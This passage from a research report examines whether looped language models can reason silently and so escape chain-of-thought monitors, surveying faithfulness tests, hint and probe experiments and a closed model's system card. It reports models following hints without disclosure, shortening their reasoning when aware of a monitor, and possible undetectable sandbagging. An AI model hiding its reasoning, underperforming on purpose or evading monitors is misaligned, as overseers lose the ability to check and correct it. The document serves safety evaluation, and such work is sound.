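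*LoopCoder-v2* (2026) comes closest to running this experiment. It compares two versions of a looped model that runs its loop twice, one that answers directly and one fine-tuned to write out its reasoning. Looping alone added less than ten points on reasoning benchmarks, but looping and writing together added more than the sum of their separate gains, as in model B. Some of that combined gain may come from the extra training rather than from writing out the reasoning.

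Extra loops also raised Huginn's GSM8K scores far more when the model could write out its reasoning. But the scores with and without written reasoning come from different teams and start from different loop counts, so this is only a rough comparison.

Zhu and colleagues tested Ouro's Thinking models at one to eight loops, but always with written reasoning. On OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems, the 1.4B model scored 2% with one loop, 60% with two and 72% with four. These scores show that the model needs its loops to reason in writing, but there are no results without written reasoning to show what it could do with loops alone.

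Measuring the length of the text can't replace this experiment. Inkling's research model wrote less at higher loop counts, which would fit model A but has other possible explanations. *Internalizing Chain-of-thought into Looped Transformers* similarly points out that the number of written tokens need not reflect how much serial computation a model performs.

### Cutting and altering the text

Even in model A, the text might determine the answer whenever it is present, so the evaluator also has to change the text's content.

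Lanham and colleagues at Anthropic introduced the standard tests in 2023. In one, they cut the chain of thought off at different points and made the model answer immediately. If the model gave the same answer after the first few sentences as after the full text, it hadn't needed the rest. In another, they inserted a mistake into one step and let the model continue. How much models relied on their text varied widely between tasks, and larger models often relied on it less. If larger models rely on it less because they compute more in each pass, extra loops could have the same effect.

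Researchers still use both kinds of test. *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) applies counterfactual edits to written reasoning. *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?* (Dilgren and Wiegreffe, 2026) removes whole steps from the end of small ordinary models' written reasoning. On logic puzzles, the models needed 47% to 98% of their text before their answers settled.

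Inserted errors are especially useful for a looped model. Suppose a planted error changes the answer in 70% of cases at two loops but only 25% at eight. The loops may be recomputing the correct value, but the model may also have spotted the error. The evaluator should let it continue writing after the error and count three outcomes:

- The answer follows the error, which is evidence that the model used the text.
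- The model corrects the error in writing, so a monitor can see how it recovered.
- The model gives the correct answer without any written correction, which suggests that it did the relevant work silently.

A second edit should change a number that is irrelevant to the answer. If this edit also changes many answers, the edits are probably just disrupting the model.

### Hints that take work to use

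The reverse test gives the model a hint that points to a wrong answer and checks whether its text shows how it used the hint. In a 2025 study by Emmons and colleagues, Gemini models sometimes followed simple hints, which stated an answer outright, without mentioning them. The models rarely followed complex hints, which they had to decode, and when they did, they reasoned about them openly.

In *CoT monitoring still only breaks on simple tasks* (2026), Dhoot repeated the experiment with 11 models from six families. Each model received 60 difficult science questions that it could usually answer without a hint. A typical complex hint gives the answer as the letter numbered (X + D) mod 4, where A is 0, B is 1 and so on. With X = 23 and D = 3, 26 mod 4 is 2, so the hint points to C.

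Models silently followed simple hints 3 to 38 percentage points more often than they chose the same answer with no hint. For complex hints, the largest increase was 5 points. When models followed a complex hint, they wrote out the decoding. Dhoot notes that these results don't explain why models followed so few complex hints. They may have been unable to decode the hints silently, or less willing to follow a wrong answer once they had to reason about it.

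To separate ability from willingness, Dhoot measured how much models needed text to decode each hint:

decode-necessity = decoding accuracy with CoT − decoding accuracy when answering immediately

Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 could decode hints based on multiplying large numbers without writing anything, while most other models could not. The task is easier than it looks, because (381 × 350) mod 4 depends only on the last two digits of each number. Even when models could decode a hint silently, they concealed its use less than 30% of the time. Their openness therefore did not come only from needing to write out the calculation, and Dhoot warns that it could disappear if developers optimized models against monitors.

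A looped model would overturn the main result if extra loops let it decode complex hints silently and it then followed them without saying so. An evaluator would need to show three changes as the loop count rises with the same weights:

1. Decode-necessity falls toward zero.
2. The model follows complex hints well above the no-hint rate.
3. Its text neither mentions the hint nor shows the decoding.

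The first change alone would show only that the model can hide its use of the hint, so the second and third are needed to show that it does.

One of Dhoot's hint types would suit this test well. It starts with x = 3 and replaces x with (83x + 15) mod 97 three times, which gives 70, then 5, then 42. Dividing 42 by 4 leaves a remainder of 2, so the hint again points to C. Each step needs the previous result, and the evaluator can raise the number of steps from three to five or eight to see whether extra loops let the model decode longer chains.

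Nobody appears to have published this test for a looped model. None of Dhoot's 11 models is known to be looped, and the monitor tests on Ouro mostly used cues that the model could copy. A negative result from Ouro would be weak evidence unless the model could decode the hints silently.

### Cutting and adding loops

*SanSi* (2026), which introduces a looped decision-making model, gives clear evidence that loops can replace written steps. In its "liar chain" task, each person says that another is lying or telling the truth, and the model must work out whether the last person is truthful. The number of links sets the number of dependent steps. The model reached at least 75% accuracy on chains of up to three steps with one loop, six with two and 11 with four, although the longest chain in training had eight steps.

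On chains of nine to 16 steps, accuracy was 49.9% with one loop, no better than guessing, and rose only to 72.6% with eight. Running more than the eight loops used in training didn't help.

Results are harder to interpret when the evaluator doesn't know how many steps a task takes. Cutting loops from a trained model reduces its computation, but it also sends the output step a kind of state that it may never have seen in training. Dau, Khuat and Nguyen (2026), in *Beyond Depth Truncation*, tested how much each change matters in a 543-million-parameter mathematics model with two different repeating blocks. They used three controls:

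- The repeat control replaces the missing iterations with extra runs of the last one kept, so that the total number of block runs stays the same.
- The suffix control keeps the last iterations instead of the first, to check whether it matters which ones run.
- Recalibration adjusts how confident the output step is at each depth, without otherwise changing its predictions.

Cutting the model from eight block runs to one made its text predictions much worse. The repeat control recovered 48% of the loss, although it ran only the first iteration of the first block. Adding that block's later iterations recovered nothing more. The remaining loss came from leaving out the second block, which has its own weights. Poor calibration accounted for 26% of the apparent effect in a separate calculation.

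Dau and colleagues conclude that cutting depth greatly overstates how much the extra iterations contribute. That goes a little too far as a conclusion about hidden reasoning, because a loop works by running one block repeatedly on its own output, so the 48% may include useful silent work. Their calibration result is easier to apply. The calibration problem disappeared in Huginn, which trained with many loop counts. In a model that had trained at one depth, another 1,000 training steps with varying depths cut the problem from 29.9% to 5.1% of the apparent effect. Loop-cutting experiments are therefore more trustworthy on models trained at several loop counts.

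Early exit is a less invasive version of the same test. The evaluator reads the model's preferred token after every loop and notes when it stops changing. Olszowiec, Tomaszewska and colleagues (2026) did this for eight models in *Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models*. In six of them, including all four Ouro models, 76% to 89% of the generated tokens settled after the first loop. Huginn's tokens settled more slowly, with 33% settled after one loop and 90% only after eight to 11.

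Despite these figures, Ouro still needs its later loops. When Ouro-2.6B-Thinking writes with only one loop, it scores 3% on AIME. Olszowiec and colleagues generated the text with every loop running, then checked which tokens the earlier loops would have chosen. If the first loop settles 80% of a 1,000-token solution, later loops still change 200 tokens, and one of those may be the number that decides the answer.

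The computation can also continue after the preferred token has settled. In Ouro and two other models, 73% to 88% of the change in token probabilities came after the preferred token had stopped changing. Luo and Yu (2026) likewise found in *Prediction Dynamics in Depth-Recurrent Language Models* that intermediate answers in Huginn and Ouro can match the final answer while their scores keep changing.

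### Decoding the state after each loop

If the states between loops were readable, a monitor could check them along with the text. The simplest way to read them, the logit lens, applies the model's output step to an intermediate state to see which tokens score highest. For Huginn, researchers can also use the coda lens, which runs the state through the model's closing layers before the output step.

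*Latent Chain-of-Thought?* used the logit lens and the coda lens on arithmetic questions that Huginn answered with no written reasoning. The two methods could give very different readings of the same state. After the fourth layer of Huginn's repeating block, the logit lens produced words such as "unity" and "friendships", while the coda lens produced digits. After the first layer, the logit lens produced digits and the coda lens did not.

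The researchers then looked for a hidden chain of thought in how Huginn processed 67 questions that it answered correctly. For 2 × 3 + 1, a model reasoning step by step should first favor 6, the intermediate result, and then 7. But in the early loops, the intermediate and final results rose together, usually with the final result ahead. In most cases they swapped places around the sixth loop, which might mean the model was revising its answer, but the study found no clear sequence of steps.

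Ouro's intermediate states are easier to decode because training required the output step to work after every loop. Wang and Reid (2026), in *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens*, decoded them with a method that estimates how each state affects later output. When they asked about the currency of the country shaped like a boot, the decoded words in the first loop were about boots and shoes. From the second loop, they included Italy, which the prompt never named. For 47 + 38, "eighty" appeared after the second loop, but the answer didn't settle until the fourth. A text monitor would miss these intermediate steps if the model wrote only the answer.

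Zhu and colleagues claim that Ouro's latent steps are better aligned with its final answers than a written chain of thought is. They tested this on a task in which the model judges whether two questions mean the same thing. For an ordinary reasoning model, Qwen3-4B-Thinking, a simple classifier trained on internal data predicted the final answer almost perfectly. They take this to mean that the written reasoning hardly affected the answer. In Ouro, the state from one loop did not reliably predict the next loop's answer, and only 36.1% of answers after the second loop matched those after the fourth.

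Zhu and colleagues interpret this disagreement as a sign that the loops help produce the answer instead of justifying one already chosen. But random answers to a yes-or-no question would agree half the time, so 36.1% agreement suggests that the second loop systematically favors the opposite answer. A poorly calibrated early output could explain that as easily as reasoning could. They acknowledge that they could not manipulate the latent steps, so they didn't directly test whether those steps caused the answer.

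Low agreement is also a problem for a safety measure they propose, in which a filter checks an early loop's draft before the final loop confirms it. On questions like these, the filter would often check a different answer from the one the user receives.

Decoding has worked better on models that pass hidden states from token to token. Dilgren and Wiegreffe studied Coconut and a similar method called CODI, and first checked whether the models needed the hidden steps. On two sets of logic puzzles, the models almost always gave the same answers without them. On grade-school mathematics, where the hidden steps did matter, the researchers could find a complete expected solution in the decoded states for 65% to 93% of correct answers.

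That is encouraging, but it may not carry over to loops. Coconut and CODI learned to reason from worked solutions with the steps written out, which encouraged their states to follow those steps. Ordinary training of a looped model provides no such steps.

### Probes and their controls

A linear probe is a simple classifier trained to predict a property, such as whether an answer is correct, from a model's hidden states. Probes can detect information that never appears in the model's text, so they might recover some of what a text monitor misses.

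*Loop as a Bridge* (Chen, Liu and Shao, 2026) compared Ouro's written judgments with judgments that probes made from its hidden states, at one to eight loops. The judgments were about whether answers were safe and whether mathematical solutions were correct. With more loops, the written judgments generally improved, while the probes slowly became less accurate. The gap narrowed partly because the probes could extract less from the hidden states. Adding loops may therefore make a probe-based monitor slightly less accurate.

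A probe's accuracy doesn't show that the loops produced the information it found. In *When Depth Adds Nothing* (2026), Fatima trained a tiny looped model with reinforcement learning on a task whose input sometimes leaked a way to earn the reward. Probes at every loop depth scored a perfect 1.0 (chance is 0.5), but so did probes on the model before reinforcement learning and probes on the input alone. A single yes-or-no feature recording whether the input contained the leak scored 0.99.

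The probes could have succeeded by recognizing the leak in the input, without detecting how the model used it. Fatima recommends that every study of this kind include a probe on the input alone. For a looped model, the useful figure is how much a probe on a later loop improves on that baseline. A probe for deception needs the same baseline, because it might only learn to recognize prompts that invite deception.

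Information can also be present in a state without helping the model. Wang and Reid gave Huginn a passage and asked who wrote it. The passage's language could be read from the hidden state every time, but the model got the author wrong in all eight cases.

### Changing the state between loops

To show that a model uses a state, researchers have to change that state and see whether the answer changes, as they do with text. Wang and Reid replaced one concept with another inside Ouro while it was working out an answer. The answer changed as intended in 38% of trials when they replaced the concept in loops two to four, but in only 21% when they replaced it in loop two alone.

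When the single edit failed, the new answer typically rose to seventh place by the end of the second loop, then fell to 44th by the fourth as the original answer returned to first. The later loops had rebuilt what the edit removed. This may explain another result from Chen and colleagues, who inserted concepts into Ouro's states and asked the model to name them. The model's performance improved reliably only when they inserted the concept in the final loop.

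A small edit with no effect is poor evidence that a loop does nothing, because a larger edit to the same loop may change the answers. Deleting a single concept in Ouro's second loop left all 42 correct answers unchanged, but deleting ten related directions from the state at that loop left only six correct. Deleting ten random directions left at least 87% correct, so the damage came from the specific content removed.

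Huginn behaves differently because it receives the prompt again at every loop. Wang and Reid swapped the prompt partway through, and the model gave the new prompt's answer in all 30 tests, even when the swap came at the 12th of 16 loops. Traces of the old answer faded within about two loops. On these short factual questions, Huginn seems to keep recomputing its answer from the prompt instead of building a long chain of results. This may help explain why extra loops add so little to its silent reasoning.

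An evaluator could combine these edits with the text tests by giving the text and the hidden state conflicting values. If a problem has an intermediate value of 12, the evaluator could change it to 15 in the text and to 20 in the hidden state, then see which value the final answer reflects. Repeating this at several loop counts would show whether adding loops makes the answer follow the hidden state instead of the text. In a model like Ouro, the hidden-state edit would have to be applied in every remaining loop, or later loops might undo it.

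These methods work best on information that affects the next token. Wang and Reid warn that their lens can't detect information the model stores but isn't currently using. A plan for a later action could be missing from both the written text and the decoded states.

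## Whether the hardest problems still require written reasoning

A looped model can do without written reasoning only if its loops supply everything the text would have. Text mainly supplies sequential steps, and problems differ greatly in how many they need. Checking 1,000 invoices for arithmetic errors is a long job, but no invoice depends on another, so 1,000 people could finish in the time it takes to check one. A problem's serial depth is the smallest number of dependent steps needed to solve it with a realistic amount of parallel work. Long problems often have low serial depth, and some problems that seem to need many sequential steps have shortcuts.

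### Shortcuts through long chains

Imagine a row of numbered lockers, each holding a slip with the number of another locker. The task is to start at one locker, follow the slips for 1,024 moves and report where the trail ends. Following them one at a time takes 1,024 rounds. Repeated doubling takes ten:

1. In the first round, replace every slip with the slip in the locker it points to. Each slip now points two moves ahead.
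2. Do the same with the new slips, so that each one points four moves ahead.
3. After k rounds, each slip points 2ᵏ moves ahead, and 2¹⁰ is 1,024.

In general, n moves take about log₂ n rounds. This method requires more total work, because every round updates all the lockers, not just the one on the trail. Attention suits it well because every position in the text can look something up at the same time. *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts* proves that a single layer can follow p pointers through a sequence of letters in ⌊log₂ p⌋ + 2 loops, which is 12 loops for 1,024 pointers. In its experiments with 32 pointers, one layer run once got 49.0% of answers right, compared with 25% for guessing. The same design looped six times got 99.5%, and an ordinary six-layer model got 99.6%.

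Other chains have no publicly known shortcut. In one such chain, each step squares the current number, divides by a fixed number N and keeps the remainder. With N = 77 and a start of 3, the sequence runs 9, 4, 16, 25, 9. Doubling still works here because a table of all 77 possible remainders is small enough to write down. If N has 600 digits, the table would be too large to store, and the solver has to do the squarings one by one. Someone who knows the prime factors of N can skip ahead, so only solvers who don't know them need the full sequence of squarings.

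A test of serial reasoning can fail if a model can take shortcuts. One of Dhoot's hints repeatedly replaces x with (83x + 15) mod 97. Although each step uses the previous result, the steps can be combined. Two steps are equivalent to the single step (2x + 96) mod 97, and four are equivalent to (4x + 94) mod 97. A model that combined steps this way could decode an eight-step hint in about four rounds. Squaring x at each step instead of multiplying it by 83 would remove this particular shortcut.

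### How many loops the theory requires

In *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2025) studied what a transformer gains when its loop count grows with the logarithm of the input length. Without such growth, a transformer can solve only problems in TC⁰, the class solvable by constant-depth circuits whose gates can take majority votes. This limit is higher than the AC⁰ limit that Li, Liu and colleagues found, because Merrill and Sabharwal let numerical precision grow slowly with the input. Making the model wider doesn't let it solve problems outside TC⁰ unless the width grows faster than any polynomial in the input length.

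With about log₂ n loops, a transformer can recognize any regular language. These are the problems that a person could solve by reading the input once while remembering one of a fixed number of states, such as which of three cups hides a ball after a series of swaps. An ordinary model can do the same for inputs of limited length, if it has enough layers:

layers needed = 4⌈log₂ n⌉ + 5

By this formula, 32 layers are enough for 64 swaps and 80 layers for 262,144. Merrill and Sabharwal quote slightly higher limits because they skip the rounding.

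Logarithmic looping also solves graph connectivity, the question of whether a route exists between two points in a network. In each round, the model checks whether known routes connect each pair of points through some third point. This doubles the length of route it can detect, so a network of 1,000 points takes ten rounds. But the proof requires one blank token for every combination of three points, or a billion tokens for this network, so on large networks the model would run out of workspace long before it ran out of depth. The proof also requires some attention heads that can look ahead in the text, which standard language models lack.

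Writing about log n tokens doesn't help a transformer as much as looping about log n times. A transformer that writes only that many tokens stays inside TC⁰. Each loop updates every position at once, whereas each written token adds just one position, so a loop helps more than a token on problems that can be solved faster in parallel.

Models can learn such shortcuts. Merrill and Sabharwal trained ordinary transformers to track shuffles of five objects and measured the longest sequence on which each model stayed at least 95% accurate. The depth needed to track n shuffles closely followed 4.8 log₂ n − 15.8, so about five extra layers doubled the length a model could track. Doubling the width added only about seven shuffles.

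How many more steps a model can handle with each added loop is therefore a clue to its method. In the liar-chain task, the number of steps *SanSi* could handle grew roughly in proportion to its loop count. This suggests that the model worked through a few links per loop, although a doubling method also exists for this task.

For a chain of reasoning without a shortcut, the only theoretical method is to replace each written step with one loop. The proof in *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts* does this by having the looped model imitate writing. A counter tracks the loop number, each loop fills in one blank position, and attention passes the result to the next loop. This takes much more computation than writing. Replacing 10,000 written tokens takes 10,000 loops over at least 10,000 positions, or at least 100 million position updates, whereas an ordinary model with a cache makes one pass per token.

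Long written reasoning can solve much harder problems than a few loops can. Li, Liu and colleagues' theorem about circuits implies that if the number of written tokens can grow as a polynomial in the input length, a transformer can solve every problem in P, the class of problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time. Some of these problems, such as evaluating an arbitrary circuit, probably have no fast parallel method, so a model whose number of loops grows only logarithmically with input length probably can't solve them in general. A model can solve them if its number of loops grows as fast as the number of written tokens would have.

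### Which separations are proved

Most of these limits depend on conjectures that two classes of problems differ. In the table, NC¹ covers problems that circuits of logarithmic depth can solve, and NL covers problems such as directed graph connectivity. NC covers all problems that a polynomial number of processors can solve in a number of rounds that grows as a power of log n.

| Separation | Consequence for transformers | Status, December 2026 |
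|---|---|---|
| AC⁰ ≠ TC⁰ | Fixed depth and fixed precision can't tell whether a long string has an odd number of 1s; about log n loops can | Proved in the 1980s |
| TC⁰ ≠ NC¹ | Fixed depth can't recognize every regular language; about log n loops can | Conjectured |
| TC⁰ ≠ NL | Fixed depth can't solve directed graph connectivity; about log n loops can | Conjectured |
| NC ≠ P | Loops growing as a power of log n can't evaluate every circuit; long written reasoning can | Conjectured |

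Tables like this now go out of date quickly. In *Open No More*, the complexity theorist Fortnow (2026) described OpenAI's release of 722 manuscripts on 6 October. They include a proof that randomness adds no power to algorithms with logarithmic memory, but nothing that brings a resolution of P versus NP closer. On 25 November, in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, Aaronson (2026) welcomed AI proofs of exact limits on the speed of matrix multiplication and of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of P ≠ NP. Aaronson now expects a proof of P ≠ NP soon.

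None of the lower bounds that Aaronson describes settles the three conjectures in the table. Those bounds concern the total number of operations, while the conjectures concern how many must happen one after another. Even a proof of P ≠ NP would leave open whether NC equals P. It is safest to treat all three conjectures as unproved and to check their status again before relying on them.

A proof that NC ≠ P would show that some problems require long chains of dependent steps as their size grows without limit, but an evaluator couldn't use it to determine whether a particular 200-line proof or software bug needs 50 dependent steps or 5,000.

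### What text supplies besides depth

Each token a model writes adds a new position whose hidden states later tokens can attend to, whereas loops rewrite the states at existing positions. A model that establishes 50 intermediate results during a proof can leave all 50 in its text, but a looped model that writes nothing has to fit them into the positions of the question. Blank tokens add room, but the developer usually has to choose how many in advance. *From Chain-of-Thought to Loops* (2026), for example, replaces written steps with a hidden workspace of fixed size that the loops refine.

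Written tokens can be wrong, but they also resist gradual corruption. If a hidden state is slightly off, the model will usually still pick the same token, and the next pass starts from that token's exact embedding. A state that goes straight into the next loop carries its errors with it. If each loop had a one-in-a-thousand chance of corrupting a stored value and nothing repaired it, the value would have a 37% chance of surviving 1,000 loops.

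Third, text provides a record of a search. A model can write down a guess, follow it to a contradiction, and go back to the line where it guessed. In a loop, the failed attempt may have overwritten the state the model needs to return to.

A model can also search without writing sentences. *Lattice Deduction Transformers* (2026) describes a Sudoku solver that keeps a list of candidate digits for every cell and eliminates unlikely ones over as many as 1,000 rounds. Each round runs four layers 16 times, so a search can be 64,000 layers deep. A person could still follow the search by reading the remaining candidates after each round, with only 64 layers between readings. Sudoku makes this easy because the board has the right amount of space to record intermediate results.

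### Grade-school mathematics without writing

The best evidence that loops can replace written reasoning in a language model comes from *Bridging the Gap Between Latent and Explicit Reasoning with Looped Transformers* (Fan, Svete and Lee, 2026). The paper uses a three-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama, with 150 blank positions inserted between each question and its answer. The blanks form six blocks of 25, with one block for each step of a typical solution. The model processes all the blanks together in six loops, then writes only the answer.

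Training used about 385,000 problems with worked solutions. One objective rewarded correct answers. Another pushed each blank position, after the last loop, to predict the matching token of the worked solution. These are the scores of four versions of the model on GSM8K:

| Version | GSM8K accuracy |
|---|---|
| Answers at once, without loops | 38.3% |
| Looped, with training on answers only | 63.3% |
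| Looped, with training on answers and worked steps | 70.0% |
| Writes out its reasoning | 71.5% |

The looped version scores within 1.5 points of the version that writes out its reasoning. When the worked solutions were in full sentences instead of bare calculations, the gap was 0.3 points, and the hidden reasoning took about a seventh as long as the written reasoning. This fits the distinction between long and deep problems. A solution may run to more than 100 tokens, but 99% of GSM8K solutions have at most six steps, so most of the tokens don't have to be computed one after another.

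The results don't quite fit the idea that the model uses one loop per step. Versions trained with two and three loops scored 14.6% and 23.2%, well below the version that answered at once. Low loop counts seem to have harmed the model in some way beyond limiting how many steps it could take.

The hidden reasoning in the full version is fairly readable. When Fan and colleagues applied the model's ordinary output step to the blank positions, the top prediction matched the worked solution for 70.9% of tokens. Training on answers only, without the worked steps, lowered the match to 9.4% but reduced accuracy by less than seven points. A developer who cared only about benchmark scores would have little reason to keep the hidden states readable.

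These results provide little evidence about the hardest problems. Fan and colleagues tested only math problems that take a few steps, and their method needs worked solutions for training. If a problem needs more than six steps, the model writes out the rest. Running seven loops instead of six lowered accuracy slightly, to 69.3%, so the model can't reason further just by running more loops.

### Thousands of loops on Sudoku

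Small puzzle solvers loop far more. *Scaling to Tens of Thousands of Test-Time Iterations with Loop-Native Attention Residuals* (Li, Muhtar and colleagues, 2026) introduced InfiLoop, a model with only seven million parameters. It solved 97.9% of Sudoku-Extreme, a set of 422,786 very hard puzzles. *Reasoning on the Simplex* (2026) reported 95.11% on the same puzzles for a different design that runs for up to 35,000 steps.

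InfiLoop addresses a problem that Li, Muhtar and colleagues call latent overthinking, in which later loops damage correct work. They measured it in TRM, an earlier puzzle solver that passes each loop's output unchanged to the next. TRM's accuracy peaked at 62.2% after 468 layers and fell to 58.1% by 1,872. Of the puzzles that both models solved within 36 updates, TRM no longer solved 19.7% after another 36. Changing one of TRM's states by a relative amount of 0.0001 also led to a completely different state within about 12 updates, a kind of drift that written tokens prevent.

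InfiLoop moves only part of the way toward each new output:

new state = old state + γ × (new output − old state)

InfiLoop calculates γ, a number between zero and one, from a learned score for the new output. γ averages about 0.40 while the model searches, jumps to 0.91 when an output completes the puzzle, then settles at 0.56. The model kept every solution it had found, even when the researchers disturbed its state by as much as 30%.

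The headline claim is that InfiLoop keeps improving beyond 20,000 steps. That is true, but the late gains are tiny. In a separate study, Li, Muhtar and colleagues changed only the depth and tested the model on a sample of the puzzles:

| Layers applied in sequence | InfiLoop accuracy |
|---|---|
| 936 | 86.5% |
| 1,872 | 90.9% |
| 3,744 | 92.4% |
| 24,960 | 92.74% |

Going from 3,744 layers to 24,960 gained about a third of a percentage point and used nearly seven times the computation. Most of the unsolved puzzles were hard. At 1,872 layers, InfiLoop solved all puzzles with 45 to 51 empty cells, but only 59.5% of those with 60. Overthinking isn't inevitable in the older design either, since a TRM trained with its original recipe reached 83.65% at 24,960 layers.

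These models show that a loop can run thousands of times without becoming unstable and can carry out a real search, but they are very different from language models. InfiLoop was trained separately for Sudoku, mazes and visual puzzles, and on ARC-AGI-2, a hard set of visual puzzles, it solved only 13.6% with two attempts at each. The Sudoku version was trained on a million variants of 1,000 puzzles. Its attention works in both directions across the board, and its memory stays at 583 kibibytes per puzzle no matter how long it runs. That is plenty for 81 cells, but a proof or a software project keeps producing new facts to remember. Li, Muhtar and colleagues also list scores of zero for several language models that wrote out their reasoning, but those models date from early 2025 and had no special training on Sudoku.

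### Why language models loop so little

General language models use far fewer loops. Nanbeige4.2-3B and Loopie, a 20-billion-parameter model from July 2026, use two, and Ouro uses four. Huginn, which averaged 32 loops in training, is the exception, and it is a weak reasoner.

These loop counts are far from replacing long written reasoning. Ouro-2.6B runs its 48-layer stack four times, so each token passes through 192 layers. If the model writes 10,000 tokens, the whole text allows a chain of 1.92 million layers, and fitting that chain into a single token would take 40,000 loops. Few problems need all of that depth, and the GSM8K results suggest that many need only a small fraction of it.

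Cost is one reason for the low counts. A developer who doubles the loop count roughly doubles the computation for every token, including the easy ones, while a model that writes can spend more tokens only on questions that need them. The benefit also shrinks. In language models that looped a four-layer block up to 12 times, *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts* found that accuracy grew with the logarithm of effective depth:

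accuracy = α × log(effective depth) + β

Here α and β are constants for each group of tasks. Going from 6 to 12 loops therefore gains only as much as going from 3 to 6, although it adds twice as many loops. Ordinary models with more layers followed the same kind of curve. On simple synthetic reasoning tasks, adding depth through loops helped 1.19 times as much as adding it through new layers.

Training is the other obstacle. In *LoopFormer*, Ciccone, Taati and Jeddi (2026) note that models trained at one loop count tend to break down at others, and that repeated passes often settle into states that stop changing. Ouro's drop in accuracy at eight loops is an example of the first problem. To address these problems, they tell each loop how far along the computation is and how big a step to take, and train short runs to match the result of the full run. This lets users save compute by running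 fewer loops with less damage to performance, but it doesn't extend the model's depth beyond the number of loops used in training.

Some evidence suggests that higher loop counts can work. Inkling's research version kept improving on a serial benchmark at twice the loop count used in training. InfiLoop's update rule might also transfer to language models, though Li, Muhtar and colleagues tested it only on puzzles.

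### What would show that a model no longer needs to write

A convincing test would use problems on which long written reasoning still helps. If a model does as well on a problem with 2,000 tokens of reasoning as with 20,000, that problem can't show whether loops can replace long written reasoning. Some problems should have a known depth and no obvious shortcut, such as evaluating freshly generated random circuits. Others should come from real mathematics and programming but have short answers that a program can check, because a model that has to write a full proof can reason in the proof.

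The same weights should then answer with and without writing, at several loop counts and on longer chains than the model saw in training. Here are results for an invented model:

| Dependent steps | With writing | 4 loops, no writing | 32 loops, no writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 99% | 96% | 98% |
| 64 | 97% | 12% | 95% |
| 512 | 93% | 2% | 9% |

With 32 loops, this model no longer needs to write out its reasoning for chains of 64 steps, but it still does for chains of 512. Eight times as many loops let it handle chains eight times as long, so it probably completes about two steps per loop and would need around 256 loops for the longest chains. If each extra loop doubled the number of steps it could handle, a few more loops would be enough.

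The evaluator should allow blank or filler tokens but report how many the model used. A looped model that needs 10,000 blank tokens to solve a problem still needs the extra computation they provide, even though it no longer needs to write out its reasoning.

No published language model has passed a test like this. Fan and colleagues come closest, but their problems take only about six steps, and they trained separate models for the two conditions. The same base model scored 38.3% when it answered at once and 70.0% after training with loops and blanks, so a looped model that can't yet solve a problem silently may lack only the right training. A model can also become dangerous well before it passes, because a harmful plan may need far fewer dependent steps than the hardest problems in mathematics.

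## Applying the measures to a closed model, GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is a hard case for these methods. It is far more capable than the open looped models, and OpenAI has not published the model's architecture. An outside evaluator has to work from a press report, one statement about depth, OpenAI's own test results and whatever tests can be run through the public interface.

### What OpenAI has disclosed

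On September 1, 2026, the technology news outlet The Information reported that Astra uses recurrent depth, another name for looping, citing an anonymous person with knowledge of the model's development. Hashim explains that looping is commercially attractive because it gets more performance out of a smaller, cheaper model.

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, responded within hours, writing that the depth of the computation graph for OpenAI's current frontier models, including Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. He didn't deny in the statement that Astra uses recurrence. When Hashim's publication asked for more detail, OpenAI referred it back to the statement.

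If the figure covers the whole unread path, it rules out the extremely deep designs that worry safety researchers most. But it leaves room for a large increase over the models just before Astra. GPT-4 dates from 2023, and OpenAI has published neither its depth nor that of its successors. "Within a factor of two" could mean anything from half of GPT-4's depth to double it. Suppose GPT-4 applied 100 layers per token, a later model applied 50 and Astra applies 200:

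Astra compared with GPT-4: 200 / 100 = 2

Astra compared with the later model: 200 / 50 = 4

Both models would fit Pachocki's statement. At the 22% annual growth that Sheffield and colleagues project for ordinary models, a fourfold increase would take about seven years. The statement is equally consistent with no increase. It is also unclear about whether the depth covers one token or the whole output, which matters if Astra's loops share a cache.

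### OpenAI's monitor tests

In the system card, a safety document for Astra, OpenAI compares a text-only monitor and an action-only monitor with a full-context monitor. The full-context monitor reads both the chain of thought and the actions, as OpenAI's monitor does in deployment.

The text-only monitor caught less misbehavior in Astra than in earlier models, partly because Astra writes fewer reasoning tokens. On some tests, Astra was about as easy to monitor as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The largest declines came in tests of destructive actions, covert side tasks and health questions.

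OpenAI also ran tests that gave Astra a reason to hide something. When Astra had information about a monitor, it sometimes wrote less during a covert task, and the text-only monitor occasionally missed the task. Sol had not behaved this way. Monitors that also had access to Astra's actions remained reliable. But OpenAI concluded that it probably couldn't reliably detect Astra deliberately underperforming on a test, so low scores on tests of dangerous abilities are weaker evidence that Astra lacks those abilities.

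In another test, Astra had to solve an unrelated mathematics problem without the monitor noticing. It could solve the problems, but the full-context monitor detected the attempt every time. OpenAI took this as evidence that Astra can't hide complex reasoning inside ordinary text, which is reasonable, although the monitor knew to look for irrelevant mathematics and real misbehavior may be harder to define. OpenAI also suggested that the risk may be largely limited to harmful tasks that need no written reasoning. That goes too far, because a task can benefit from writing without the text revealing its purpose. Korbak and colleagues had already pointed out that a model might write down only the harmless part of its reasoning.

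### Control over the chain of thought

The largest change in the system card is in controllability, which is how often a model can follow instructions about what its chain of thought may contain. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* treated low controllability as reassuring, because a model that can't shape its reasoning text would find it hard to mislead a monitor. These are the success rates for chains of thought between 750 and 1,250 tokens long:

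| Model | Instructions followed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Thinking | 1.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 16.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 60.9% |

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests models before release, has seen a similar change across recent models. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than AISI expected. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, recent models are better than earlier ones at leaving specified content out of their reasoning, but they still struggle to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. AISI tested the models only with explicit instructions, so the result doesn't show how often they would do this in ordinary use.

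A model can leave a topic out of its text without reasoning about it silently, so high controllability doesn't show that Astra's reasoning is hidden. It does make a clean chain of thought less reassuring. Measuring how much Astra can work out in its activations requires tests that prevent it from writing out its reasoning.

### Forty minutes of mathematics

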